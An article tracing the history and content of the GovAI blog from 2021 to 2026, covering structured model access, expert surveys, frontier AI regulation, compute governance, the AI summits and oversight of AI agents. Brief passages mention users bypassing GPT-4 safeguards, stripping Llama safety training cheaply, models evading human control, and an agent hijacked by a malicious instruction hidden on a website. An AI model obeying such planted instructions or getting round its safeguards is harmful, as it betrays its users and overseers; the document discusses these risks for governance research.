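# The GovAI blog at governance.ai, 2021 to 2026

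## How the blog began and what its archive contains

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a think tank that studies how governments and companies can manage the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence. It has offices in Washington, DC and London, publishes research papers, and runs three-month fellowships for people who want to enter the field. Allan Dafoe founded GovAI at Yale University in 2016. In 2018 it became a research centre within the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and in 2021 it left to become an independent nonprofit.

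The blog is a page of GovAI's website, now headed "Analysis". Its signed articles summarise research, explain an issue or respond to a policy decision. On 23 November 2026 the page held 31 entries, the newest from 6 November 2026. The oldest is dated April 2021, half a year before GovAI opened its present site.

### Leaving Oxford

In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Oxford told GovAI that he could not hold both appointments, and that the centre's Oxford affiliation depended on his doing so. In June GovAI announced on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism community, that it would become a nonprofit instead. It had considered this before. A nonprofit would have much less administrative overhead and more room to expand, and most of GovAI's members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. It is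 hard to know whether those reasons would have been enough without the DeepMind offer.

One reader asked in the comments whether a centre headed by a DeepMind employee could write freely about regulating AI companies. GovAI had not yet decided how to handle such conflicts. It was aiming for a board on which no single group, whether industry, policy or academia, held a majority, and it expected people to recuse themselves from decisions in which they had a clear interest.

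The leadership had also changed by the relaunch on 29 October 2021. Under the June plan, Dafoe was to stay on as co-leader, but in October GovAI named Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group, as Acting Director, with Dafoe in an advisory role as President. GovAI also published a conflict-of-interest policy. Dafoe stayed on the advisory board until 2024.

GovAI was not yet fully independent. It stayed in the same Oxford building as FHI, and the Centre for Effective Altruism was its temporary fiscal sponsor (an existing charity that takes on the legal and financial duties of a project that is not a legal entity). GovAI only finished separating from its last sponsor, Effective Ventures, in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

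The relaunch replaced a placeholder website with a full one. In the relaunch notice, GovAI said the site would cover its mission and history, research, team, events, governance and job openings. The list did not include a blog, and GovAI's planned activities did not include blogging. In 2020, its researchers had published blog posts on the EA Forum, Medium and elsewhere, according to GovAI's annual report for that year. The first article after the relaunch appeared on 20 January 2022, without an announcement that a blog had begun.

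### What kinds of post there are

The site's menu makes a single division, between "Analysis" and "Updates". Inside Analysis it helps to make another, between research posts and commentary.

A research post summarises a piece of research. Alan Chan's "Visibility into AI Agents", published on 15 May 2024, has the same title and subject as a paper Chan wrote with eleven co-authors. Commentary responds to an event. For example, a post on 4 August 2023 discussed the voluntary commitments that the White House had just secured from leading AI companies. Some posts could fit either category, such as the June 2023 proposal that AI labs share information with a UK government office. Updates are easier to recognise because GovAI speaks in them as an organisation, as in its announcement of a new policy team on 1 August 2022.

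The blog posts probably express their authors' views rather than GovAI's official position. GovAI states in its 2024 annual report that its policy advice reflects the views of individual researchers and not of the organisation. This notice covers only the five policy submissions listed beneath it, and the report's list of short analyses has no such notice. But the posts are also signed, and if a signed submission to a US standards agency is not GovAI's official position, a signed blog post is unlikely to be one.

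The series of updates starts with the relaunch notice. The annual report for 2021 followed on 5 January 2022. In it, GovAI described the move out of Oxford and the change of leadership as its main task of the year. The 2022 report came out on 26 April 2023, and the next, *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024*, on 25 July 2024. The 2024 and 2025 reports each came out early the following year. From the 2022 report onward, the update is only a short notice with a button, and the report is a separate document.

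GovAI also published calls for fellows, including the relaunch notice, which invited applications for a summer fellowship and two staff jobs. The call for the 2023 summer fellowship went out on 21 December 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* page. The fellowship posts that GovAI kept on its own blog page are mostly round-ups of each cohort's work, published in November 2022, May and December 2023, and May 2024.

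### Counting the archive

The table compares two copies of the blog page, leaving out announcements. The earlier copy dates from the summer of 2024, when GovAI still listed articles and announcements together in a single "blog" list, and its newest item is from 25 July 2024. The later copy is the "Analysis" page as it stood on 23 November 2026.

| Year | Articles, November 2026 | Articles, summer 2024 | Dates on the November 2026 page |
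|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 1 | 13 April |
| 2022 | 2 | 2 | 20 January, 11 April |
| 2023 | 11 | 12 | 7 February; 17 April; 5, 8 and 16 June; 9 and 10 July; 4 and 30 August; 20 October; 17 December |
| 2024 | 8 | 6 (to July) | 14 and 21 February; 4 March; 9 April; 15 May; 26 June; 5 August; 5 November |
| 2025 | 4 | – | 22 January, 17 February, 1 July, one undated |
| 2026 | 5 | – | 20 February, 5 March, 20 April, 29 October, 6 November |
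| Total | 31 | 21 | |

The undated entry is about sharing AI's benefits internationally. It appears between the January and February 2025 posts, and GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists it among that year's output, so it dates from 2025, though the exact day is uncertain.

An article that GovAI published on 8 August 2023 is on the 2024 list but not the 2026 one. It argued that restricting access to some AI capabilities would become increasingly necessary to prevent misuse. GovAI does not seem to have disowned the subject, since a paper on the same question by Markus Anderljung, Julian Hazell and Moritz von Knebel remains among the 2024 report's publications. The true figure for 2023 is therefore at least twelve. The total for all years is also a minimum, because it covers what GovAI keeps under "Analysis" today, and an article that disappeared before the summer of 2024 would appear in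 neither copy.

Redating looks like a smaller worry, because every article with a date on both lists has the same date on each. GovAI did change spellings in the old blurbs, from "democratisation" to "democratization" and from "labour" to "labor". The dates on announcements are less reliable. GovAI dated its three Oxford-era annual reports 31 December of their respective years, but the 2020 report cites a working paper from 2021. Those dates seem to have been chosen for filing and are probably not the days of publication.

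The page is only partly in date order. The first five entries, all from 2026, are dated 29 October, 5 March, 20 February, 6 November and 20 April, and the list runs strictly from newest to oldest only from July 2025 downward. The 2024 copy also had two articles from 2023 at the top. Presumably GovAI puts a few chosen items first. The top entry is a week older than the latest one, and in 2024 it was more than a year older.

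The count intentionally excludes announcements, which made up 14 of the 35 items on the 2024 list. Counting all "blog posts" that summer would have given a total two-thirds higher than counting only articles.

The page can be checked against GovAI's annual reports for two years, and the reports list the same eight posts for 2024 and the same four for 2025. The decline after 2023 is therefore real and not a result of deleted posts. Eight of the twelve known articles from 2023 came out between 5 June and 30 August. The page has nothing between 11 April 2022 and 7 February 2023, or between 1 July 2025 and 20 February 2026.

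### The entry from April 2021

The oldest article, GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, is dated 13 April 2021, two months before GovAI announced it was leaving Oxford and six months before the relaunch.

Most of the entry is what GovAI calls an extended abstract of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a longer paper from four months earlier. The paper's draft for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, is dated 15 December 2020 and mentions a first draft from August 2019. The entry opens with the same sentence as the paper's introduction. Six of Dafoe's seven co-authors worked at DeepMind, so the collaboration was well under way before the job that led GovAI to leave Oxford.

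The argument starts from a definition. A problem of cooperation is one in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so; driving on a motorway is an example, and so is keeping the peace. AI research, the authors argue, has mostly tried to make individual systems more intelligent, and should now also work on the ability of groups to solve problems together. They name four capabilities that this takes:

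- understanding other agents' beliefs, incentives and abilities
- communicating with them, in spite of mistrust and deception
- making commitments that hold when one side would gain by backing out
- building institutions, from informal norms to legal systems

They also want researchers to look beyond settings where everyone's interests align. Where interests partly conflict, trust and deception become problems, and an AI system acting for one person will affect others. They acknowledge that a group that cooperates better can use that skill to shut others out, and that some cooperative abilities are close to coercive ones.

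The text comes from the paper, but it is less clear when it first appeared as a web page, because the short introduction above it does not fit the date. There, GovAI credits the paper with the creation of a $15 million foundation and directs readers to the foundation's website. But the Cooperative AI Foundation dates its public announcement to 4 May 2021, three weeks after the entry, and still described itself then as "forthcoming". Dafoe was a prospective trustee and would have known early, but it is more likely that someone at GovAI wrote or revised the introduction later, perhaps when moving older material to the new site, and kept or assigned the April date. GovAI could have posted the abstract on its Oxford-era website in April, since it was already directing people to governance.ai in 2020. Either way, the entry is a poor candidate for the blog's first post, and the series proper starts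 in January 2022.

### New addresses, and how posts compare with papers

The same entry exists at two web addresses, one containing "/post/" and the other "/analysis/". Until some point in 2025, GovAI used "/post/" for both articles and announcements. All eight articles in its 2024 report have "/post/" addresses, as does a January 2025 piece on the French AI summit that the report links to. In the 2025 report, the French piece and that year's three other articles have "/analysis/" addresses, while the fellowship round-ups still have "/post/" addresses. The addresses thus came to match the split in the menu. Older citations of the blog will have the "/post/" form, so a search for only one form of address will miss some citations.

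The annual reports also show that the blog is a small part of GovAI's output. For 2024 GovAI listed 30 papers and reports, but one appears twice by mistake, so the correct total is 29, compared with eight blog posts. For 2025 it listed 28, compared with four posts, which raised the ratio from fewer than four papers and reports per post to seven.

Papers and posts are not directly comparable, because many of the papers are large collaborations in which GovAI staff were a minority, including one with 44 authors, whereas a post has between one and six. The blog also does not include all of GovAI's shorter writing. The 2024 report separately lists six opinion articles published elsewhere, three of them on the legal site Lawfare. In 2025 GovAI listed eight items under "Other Outputs", four of which were posts on its own site. Sam Manning, who works on the economics of AI, wrote or co-wrote the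 other four, three of which appeared in outside publications.

GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 people during 2025 and its spending nearly doubled to $11.9 million, so a shortage of staff does not explain the fall in posts. All of the blog's posts that year, except the one on the French summit, were closely tied to papers. Chan's post on the infrastructure that AI agents need, Peter Wills's on supervising AI developers and the undated one on benefit sharing each shared a subject and at least one author with a paper on the 2025 list.

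## 2022 and 2023: access to models, opinion surveys and rules for frontier AI

The blog's first subject after the relaunch was how AI companies should share powerful models. On 20 January 2022 GovAI published Toby Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary of a paper for the *Oxford Handbook on AI Governance*.

### Structured access

At the time, an AI lab with a new large model could open-source it, which in this debate means letting anyone download a copy, or keep it to itself. These were the two obvious options. Open-sourcing lets outside researchers study the model and lets anyone build on it, including people with harmful purposes, and the lab usually cannot see what they do. Keeping the model secret avoids such misuse by outsiders but shuts out researchers who might find the model's dangers. Labs had kept many of the previous year's most capable models entirely to themselves.

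Shevlane proposed an alternative called structured access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it through an interface, under rules. OpenAI already did this with GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Users sent text to the model and received its replies through an application programming interface (API), a channel for requests between programs. OpenAI banned some uses, such as targeted political advertising, and could monitor users and cut off those who broke the rules. Researchers had still measured GPT-3's truthfulness and biases without having a copy of the model.

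Much of the case for hosting a model instead of releasing it for download rests on the developer's ability to change course. People often learn what a technology does only when it is too widespread to withdraw, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. A developer that hosts its own model can restrict or end access when it learns of a problem, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

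Sending a model text and reading its output is a fairly shallow way to study it. OpenAI had gone a little further by letting users fine-tune GPT-3 (train it further on their own data) and obtain its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. Shevlane wanted labs to offer more. Researchers could submit code to analyse a model's internals and receive only the results, as some already do with private health records. Labs could share checkpoints, saved copies from earlier in training, so that outsiders could see when a capability appears. They could also give researchers special logins with deeper access than customers have. These options depend on how much of a model a lab can expose before an attacker could steal it, which was an open research question.

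OpenAI still set the rules itself. Shevlane suggested that a neutral third party could decide which uses to permit, and that governments could eventually require companies to let outsiders study widely used models. Without such measures, a company largely chooses its own critics, because it decides who gets deeper access to its models.

Three months later, on 11 April 2022, *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, by Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, applied the idea to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a planned US institution that would give academics computing power and data they could not afford. The post argued that the NAIRR should also give them access to trained models, mainly because studying a model costs far less than training one. Training PaLM, a new Google model, had cost an estimated $9 million to $17 million, while a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had probably cost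 about $24. That study needed at most some 10,000 prompts and 10,000 replies of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) each, or 400,000 tokens at 6 cents per thousand. Even at $100 a study, the $9.5 million needed to train one model the size of DeepMind's Gopher would pay for five such studies by each of the roughly 19,000 AI PhD students in the US.

They made three recommendations:

- The NAIRR should build an API platform for research on large models, with protections against misuse.
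- Researchers should be able to spend their NAIRR computing budgets on models behind an API, even when another organisation hosts them.
- The NAIRR should look for ways to get companies, academics and government agencies to contribute models.

Most models would be easy to access, but researchers would have to apply to use those with high potential for misuse. The authors expected companies to be hard to persuade, and suggested starting with models that academics had built themselves. The arithmetic holds up, but it favours research on model outputs. For $24, a researcher can study what GPT-3 writes, but explaining why it writes that requires access to the model's internals, which GPT-3's API did not give.

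The second post predicted that companies would become more reluctant to let others download their models, and that researchers would increasingly depend on APIs. This was right about the very best models. In 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which host them and sell access through apps and APIs. The leading labs also have stronger models that they have not released. But companies still release models that anyone can download, and the best of these are Chinese and only some months behind. So a leading lab that keeps its model behind an API probably delays the spread of similar capabilities by only months.

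### Four meanings of "AI democratisation"

Companies that favoured open release often said they were "democratising" AI. On 7 February 2023 Elizabeth Seger, in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratization”?*, separated four things they could mean:

- **Use:** making AI tools cheap and easy for ordinary people.
- **Development:** helping more people build and adapt AI systems, for example through open-source models or tools that need no coding.
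- **Benefits:** spreading the wealth that AI produces, whether through the state, philanthropy or the market.
- **Governance:** giving more people influence over decisions about how, and by whom, AI is built, used and shared.

The first three are mostly about access. Governance is about how people reach decisions, and a democratic decision can easily reduce access. Seger gives speed limits and restrictions on guns and medicines as examples.

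Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, shows how two of these, development and governance, can conflict. It served development by letting anyone who accepted its terms download and modify the model. Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, argued that nobody knows better than people in Vietnam what they need from AI. He also presented the release as a matter of governance, saying the company trusted the community more than "a centralized, unelected entity". But people can use Stable Diffusion to make damaging fake images of real people as well as art, and a single company decided to release it to everyone without giving them a say.

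Seger does not show that the public would have opposed the release, and it might not have. The conflict is over who made the decision. OpenAI's handling of GPT-3 was no more democratic by that test, since a single company wrote those rules too. But OpenAI could have changed its rules later if a legislature had told it to, while no later vote could fully undo Stability AI's release.

### Two surveys

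In spring 2023 GovAI published two surveys of what people wanted. *Preliminary Survey Results* (17 April), by Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, covered the general public, and *New Survey* (5 June), by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, covered experts.

| | Experts | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 26 April to 8 May 2023 | 17 January to 28 February 2023 |
| Sample | 92 invitations, 51 replies (55.4%) | 13,350 adults: 4,000 in the US, 9,350 in ten European countries |
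| Selection | Authors' choice, by expertise and availability | Representative samples from the polling firms YouGov and Deltapoll, with weighting |
| Question | 50 statements about what AI labs should do | One statement: AI "requires careful management" |
| Agreement | 85.2% for the average statement | 91% |

The experts worked in universities, civil society and "AGI labs", companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 statements. Seven practices got 98% agreement, which in a group this size means everyone but one person:

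- assessing risks before releasing a model
- testing for dangerous capabilities
- commissioning outside audits
- hiring red teams (people who attack a model to find its flaws)
- restricting unsafe uses
- monitoring systems after release
- reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it

The statement that drew the most disagreement was that labs should not release models much more capable than any existing ones, and only 16.2% of respondents disagreed with it. Structured access was less popular than the top-ranked practices. Giving independent researchers API access ranked 38th of 50 by average agreement, and releasing powerful models only through an API ranked 39th, though respondents still agreed with both on average.

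Schuett and colleagues picked the people they surveyed, so the results cannot show what share of AI experts in general hold a view. Of the 33 respondents who let GovAI publish their names, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic. One of the 11 was Dafoe, GovAI's founder, and the list also includes Robert Trager of GovAI. The wording also made it easy to agree, because respondents could support an outside audit without saying how long they would delay a product for it. The survey does show that a good number of well-placed people, some of them inside the labs, accepted these practices in principle, but not whether their employers would pay for them. Respondents from labs agreed most strongly, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia.

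The public survey's sample, by contrast, can represent adults in the 11 countries, but the post covers only one very general question. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the wording encourages agreement, and they put more weight on the change over time. The wording should inflate earlier and later answers about equally, so changes in agreement are better evidence than its level. In the US, agreement rose from 83% in 2018 to 91%, and the share who "totally" agreed rose from 52% to 71%. In Europe, agreement rose from 88% in 2017 to 92%, and total agreement from 53% to 68%. The European comparison is a little less exact because the 2017 question covered AI and robots together.

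Someone who trusts companies to manage AI carefully could also agree with the statement, so none of this shows that the public wanted new laws. A later Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, which addressed regulation more directly, found that most people trust their own country to regulate AI.

### Rules for frontier models

On 10 July 2023, a day after a post about the UK's planned AI summit, GovAI published its main regulatory proposal of the period, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager. It summarises a white paper of the same title by 24 authors (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). In it, they cite the expert survey in support of their safety standards, but at least seven of the 24 had answered that survey, so the support is not very independent.

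"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defines frontier AI models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as designing chemical weapons or evading human control. The definition does not require proof of these capabilities, which matters because some of the proposed rules would apply before anyone knows what a model can do.

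Three things make such models hard to regulate. First, new abilities can appear without warning, even after release, when users connect a model to other tools or find better ways to prompt it. Without intensive testing, a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. Second, developers cannot reliably control how a released model behaves. Users find ways around its refusals, and harmful requests can look just like harmless ones. Third, models can proliferate. Training a frontier model is expensive, but running one is much cheaper, so if someone steals a model or its developer releases it openly, far more people could misuse it than could build one. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted it on several websites.

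The authors propose three building blocks for regulation:

- **Standards:** a process in which companies, academics and civil society write safety standards and update them quickly.
- **Visibility:** ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, such as disclosure rules, monitoring and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Compliance:** ways to make developers follow the standards, from voluntary certification to fines and perhaps licences.

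The standards would include risk assessments, outside scrutiny, release decisions that depend on the assessed risk, and monitoring after release. Anderljung and colleagues compared a licence to release a model with new drug approval, and a licence to develop one with the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the US. They did not want to require licences for the models of 2023, because they thought this could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Licensing would make sense only for the most dangerous activities, and only where other rules looked inadequate.

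The usual objection to licensing is that it protects the companies that already have licences. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also listed regulatory capture (a regulator coming to serve the industry it oversees) by powerful incumbents among the risks of frontier rules. The white paper was especially open to this suspicion because seven of its authors, including three of the six lead authors, listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. In the blog post, Anderljung and colleagues call the suspicion "healthy" and leave regulatory capture as an open question.

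The white paper contains a fuller reply. Frontier models would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars to create, so the rules would affect only a handful of rich companies. Governments could subsidise smaller organisations' compliance costs, act against companies that abuse their dominance, and support wide access to low-risk systems. To prevent capture, regulators could consult independent experts and make officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can still strengthen incumbents, and say its designers should actively work against this.

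That reply works for small companies building products on other people's models, but less well for a new company about to train its first frontier model, the competitor an incumbent would most like to keep out. Help with compliance costs would be minor next to the cost of training. Such a company needs a regulator that grants licences promptly and on equal terms. The authors left the choice of regulator and the checks on its power to later work.

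Parts of all three building blocks have since become law. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The Act also lets the European Commission impose fines. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted with companies and civil society, sets out how developers can comply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It also protects whistleblowers and carries civil penalties. Neither law requires a licence to train or release a model.

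### The shorter posts of 2023

Two shorter posts were about what governments could get from companies without passing a law. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (16 June), Mulani and Whittlestone asked AI labs to report voluntarily to the UK government on their largest models, covering the computing power used and the results of capability tests. The first report would ideally arrive a month before training began, much sooner than the "early access" to models that three labs had just promised.

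The White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies in July. On 4 August, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien welcomed the promises on testing and security but noted that the companies had not said when they would release a model openly or how bad test results would affect a launch. They also questioned how much force the promises would have without legislation. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later gave grounds for this doubt in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored companies on their public conduct and found large differences between them.

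On 30 August, Trager, Kreps and Harack proposed an international body that would certify countries' AI regulations, as existing bodies do for aviation and shipping (*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*). Members would ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified countries, and might also stop selling them specialised chips. The threat to withhold chips would have worried China, judging by Heide's 8 June post, *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. China's Politburo had just endorsed general AI for the first time, and Beijing's city government called the need for computing power "urgent". The threat may since have weakened, because the Chinese state now builds computing centres as part of its AI strategy, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025).

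On 20 October, Adan argued in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* that AI capabilities spread, so a single country that fails to control a tool for designing biological weapons could endanger everyone. Adan added that countries are more likely to stay committed to the rules if they take part early, but accepted that small groups of rich countries agree faster.

The last post of the year, Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* (17 December), returned to the safeguards that structured access depends on. It reviewed the available methods, including fine-tuning, content filters and monitoring, and found none wholly reliable. Although OpenAI spent six months on safety work for GPT-4, users got around its safeguards within 24 hours of release. Open models were more vulnerable, and one study found that the safety training of several Llama models could be undone for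 under $200.

In August, Anderljung and Hazell had advised governments and companies to prefer measures that limit or punish harm, because restricting a capability also hurts legitimate users. Their post, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, which is now missing from GovAI's list, made an exception where the possible harm was very large, other measures were weak or the restriction could be precise. Clifford thought the benefits of the models of 2023 probably outweighed their harms, but that if a future model could help someone carry out a biological attack, the responsible course might be to hold it back until the safeguards improved. Shevlane had hoped labs could avoid such secrecy.

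## 2024 to 2026: computing power, AI agents, summits and company safety policies

In February 2024 GovAI published two posts on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. The rules it had proposed for frontier models in 2023 depended on governments knowing who was building them, and tracking compute is one way to find out.

### Why compute can be governed

On 14 February Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, argued that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms, for four reasons:

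- It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity.
- It is excludable, because chips are physical goods that a government can keep from a buyer.
- It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and the operations they perform.
- Its supply is concentrated. A few companies, and often only one, dominate each main step in making advanced chips.

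A government could require cloud companies to identify customers who buy very large amounts of compute. Internet traffic could also help it tell whether a cluster is training a model or serving users, without reading anyone's data, because serving users needs constant traffic while training usually uses data stored on site. It could also subsidise compute for academics or for research on clean energy.

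The ideas for enforcement were more speculative. Manufacturers might design chips that connect at high speed to only a few others, so a buyer could not combine thousands of them for one training run. No such chips existed. Several parties might also share cryptographic control over whether a risky training run could start, as with the electronic locks on nuclear weapons.

The post summarises a 19-author report by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Five of the 19 listed an OpenAI affiliation. Heim and colleagues warned that monitoring could leak private data and that officials or companies could abuse central control of compute. They wanted controls to cover only large-scale AI computing, and to apply in advance only where the possible harm was too large to compensate afterwards.

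Controls on large-scale computing miss dangerous models that need little computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4. Another GovAI post, published on 5 August 2024, argued that specialised biological tools may pose greater biological risks than chatbots and will probably need their own policies. A post dated 20 April 2026 added that coding agents could help people get round safeguards by modifying harmful biological tools or building new ones.

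Compute thresholds may also be becoming less useful for general-purpose models. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* later pointed out that training compute becomes a worse guide to what a model can do if companies improve results by letting the model compute for longer as it answers.

### What happens when training gets cheaper

The second post, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* by Heim and Pilz, came out on 21 February. It reported that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. According to the post, the cost fell because the number of operations a dollar buys had doubled about every two years and better algorithms had halved the operations needed about every nine months. Together, those rates would cut the cost about 160-fold over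 four years, reasonably close to the actual 200-fold fall.

Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of reaching any given capability halves every year. A capability that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in three years, so many more groups could afford it. Heim and Pilz call this the access effect. But a company that still spent $100 million would by then get eight times as much effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better hardware and algorithms. This is the performance effect. The company would still be ahead of the groups spending $12.5 million, which would only have matched its capability from three years earlier.

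In this example the smaller group stays three years behind for as long as the trend lasts. If costs fell to a quarter each year instead, a group with the same eighth of the leader's budget would be only a year and a half behind. Faster progress therefore preserves the lead but shortens what Heim and Pilz call the critical period, the time between a leader discovering a dangerous capability and many others being able to reproduce it. They wanted leading companies to use that time to warn governments and build defences. Where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be in biology, they thought governments might have to limit access to compute to extend the period.

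The model rests on two assumptions that are not quite true: that everyone benefits equally from better technology, and that budgets stay constant. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and can keep their best algorithms secret, which widens the gap. The gap narrows when ideas spread between labs, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists gossip, researchers changing jobs and labs rebuilding a rival's methods from public information as ways this happens. A leader that releases its model for anyone to download ends the critical period at once.

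### Four posts on the AI summits

GovAI published one post before each of the first two international AI summits, at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024, and two before the third, in Paris in February 2025.

The first, *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* by Garfinkel and Heim, appeared on 9 July 2023 and reported ideas from a small GovAI workshop. It listed six possible results of the summit: joint statements by governments, first steps towards new international institutions, publicity for British policies, commitments from AI labs, better public understanding of the risks, and further summits. One suggested commitment was for labs to pause development if a model's test results crossed a set threshold.

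Workshop participants disagreed about whether to invite China to the summit. Several wanted it there because the G7 and the OECD would exclude it, and because it would be more likely to accept rules it had helped to write. One thought its presence would make the summit less productive. Inviting China could also put off other summit participants and make some subjects hard to discuss openly.

The UK did invite China, which signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the US, the EU and others, for a total of 29 signatories. Seven companies published reports on their safety practices, and the UK launched an AI Safety Institute to test models. Much of what was on the July list happened in some form, which was likely because the list was so broad.

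In *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit* (4 March 2024), Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues worried that governments and companies might keep coming to the AI safety summits but stop sending senior people or agreeing to anything difficult. To prevent this, they wanted the Seoul summit to make the risks clearer, show progress since Bletchley and begin a long-term plan. They also asked for early findings from the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, and for companies to commit to following and updating their safety policies, ideally with thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

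Both requests were met at the Seoul summit, where the interim report came out and 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. China did not sign the governments' declaration this time, but one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the companies' commitments.

The two posts before Paris were more about keeping these gains. The first summit focused on the safety of advanced AI, but Seoul added innovation and inclusivity, and Paris was to have five tracks, with safety as part of one. In *The AI Summit Series*, published on 5 November 2024, Velasco argued that this wider agenda would make the series hard to distinguish from the G7, the G20 and the UN's AI meetings, and that senior leaders could not attend them all. Velasco wanted the summits to concentrate on advanced AI, work closely with the national safety institutes and give companies and civil society a real role.

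*What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, published by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues on 22 January 2025, gave three criteria for the Paris summit's success: securing the future of the summit series, bringing in senior people from both the US and China, and checking progress on earlier promises. They thought that locking in existing commitments might matter more than strengthening them, since asking for too much could drive the new Trump administration away.

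The summits continued after Paris, where the US and the UK refused to sign the final statement. India hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026, and more than 90 countries, including the US and China, signed the declaration. The summits therefore did about as well on participation as GovAI's authors could have hoped.

The summits did much less well at staying focused. They are often closer to trade shows than to serious talks about governance, and civil society still has little influence over their agendas, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. The safety institutes' network has dropped "safety" from its name to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and has turned to the science of testing, as its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) explains. The broader agenda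 may have helped attract more countries, in which case Velasco's narrower series would have attracted fewer.

By 2025, GovAI's agenda had widened to include sharing AI's benefits internationally. A post that year introduced a report on why countries would share the benefits, how they could do it and whether it is feasible, a subject that GovAI considered largely unexplored.

### Keeping track of AI agents

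An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal with little supervision. Because nobody watches each step, a user may not notice when an agent misbehaves, and a business may not know that it is dealing with an agent. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (15 May 2024), Chan proposed three remedies, mainly for the companies that run agents for users, which can usually see all of an agent's inputs and outputs.

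- **Identifiers** tell others that they are dealing with an agent. A bank could receive a unique ID with each payment an agent makes.
- **Real-time monitoring** catches problems as they happen, for example by asking the user to approve any payment above a certain sum.
- **Activity logs** keep a record, for harms that people only recognise later.

People who run agents on their own hardware can ignore these measures. Chan answered that banks and other services could turn away agents that lack an ID. But services could then reject agents from companies they had not approved, and detailed records of what an agent does reveal a lot about its user. Chan suggested limiting the measures to areas such as finance and law, or recording only that an agent used a tool, not what it did with it.

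In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, published on 1 July 2025, Chan argued that private companies should build most of this infrastructure because they can profit from it. Users want agents with spending limits and a way to undo actions, and websites want to tell a paying customer's agent from a spam bot. Chan found only one job that clearly needs a government, which is giving agents' protocols access to the systems that verify official IDs.

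Companies have less reason to guard against failures that spread. If several businesses use the same agent to manage their stock, for example, an attacker could hijack the agent at all of them with one malicious instruction hidden on a supplier's website. Chan thought the case for government action was stronger here, but still advised officials only to monitor for now and to step in if they found evidence of failure.

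Chan's own examples fit poorly with that advice. US regulators standardised the "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices plunge after the crash of 1987, and the US set up its council for monitoring financial risks after the crisis of 2008. If AI agents follow the same pattern, the evidence that justifies acting will come from a disaster.

### Supervision, and Anthropic's new safety policy

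In a GovAI post of 17 February 2025, Peter Wills argued for supervising frontier developers to limit the risks of advanced AI while keeping the benefits of innovation. Under supervision, which governments already use for banks, officials monitor each firm continuously, can demand information and use their judgment to decide what it must fix. This suits a field that changes faster than legislators can write detailed rules, but it requires officials who know enough to question the companies' engineers.

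Where there is no such supervisor, a lot depends on the companies' own safety policies. Anthropic published the first of these, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The original RSP consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place or pause development and deployment. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

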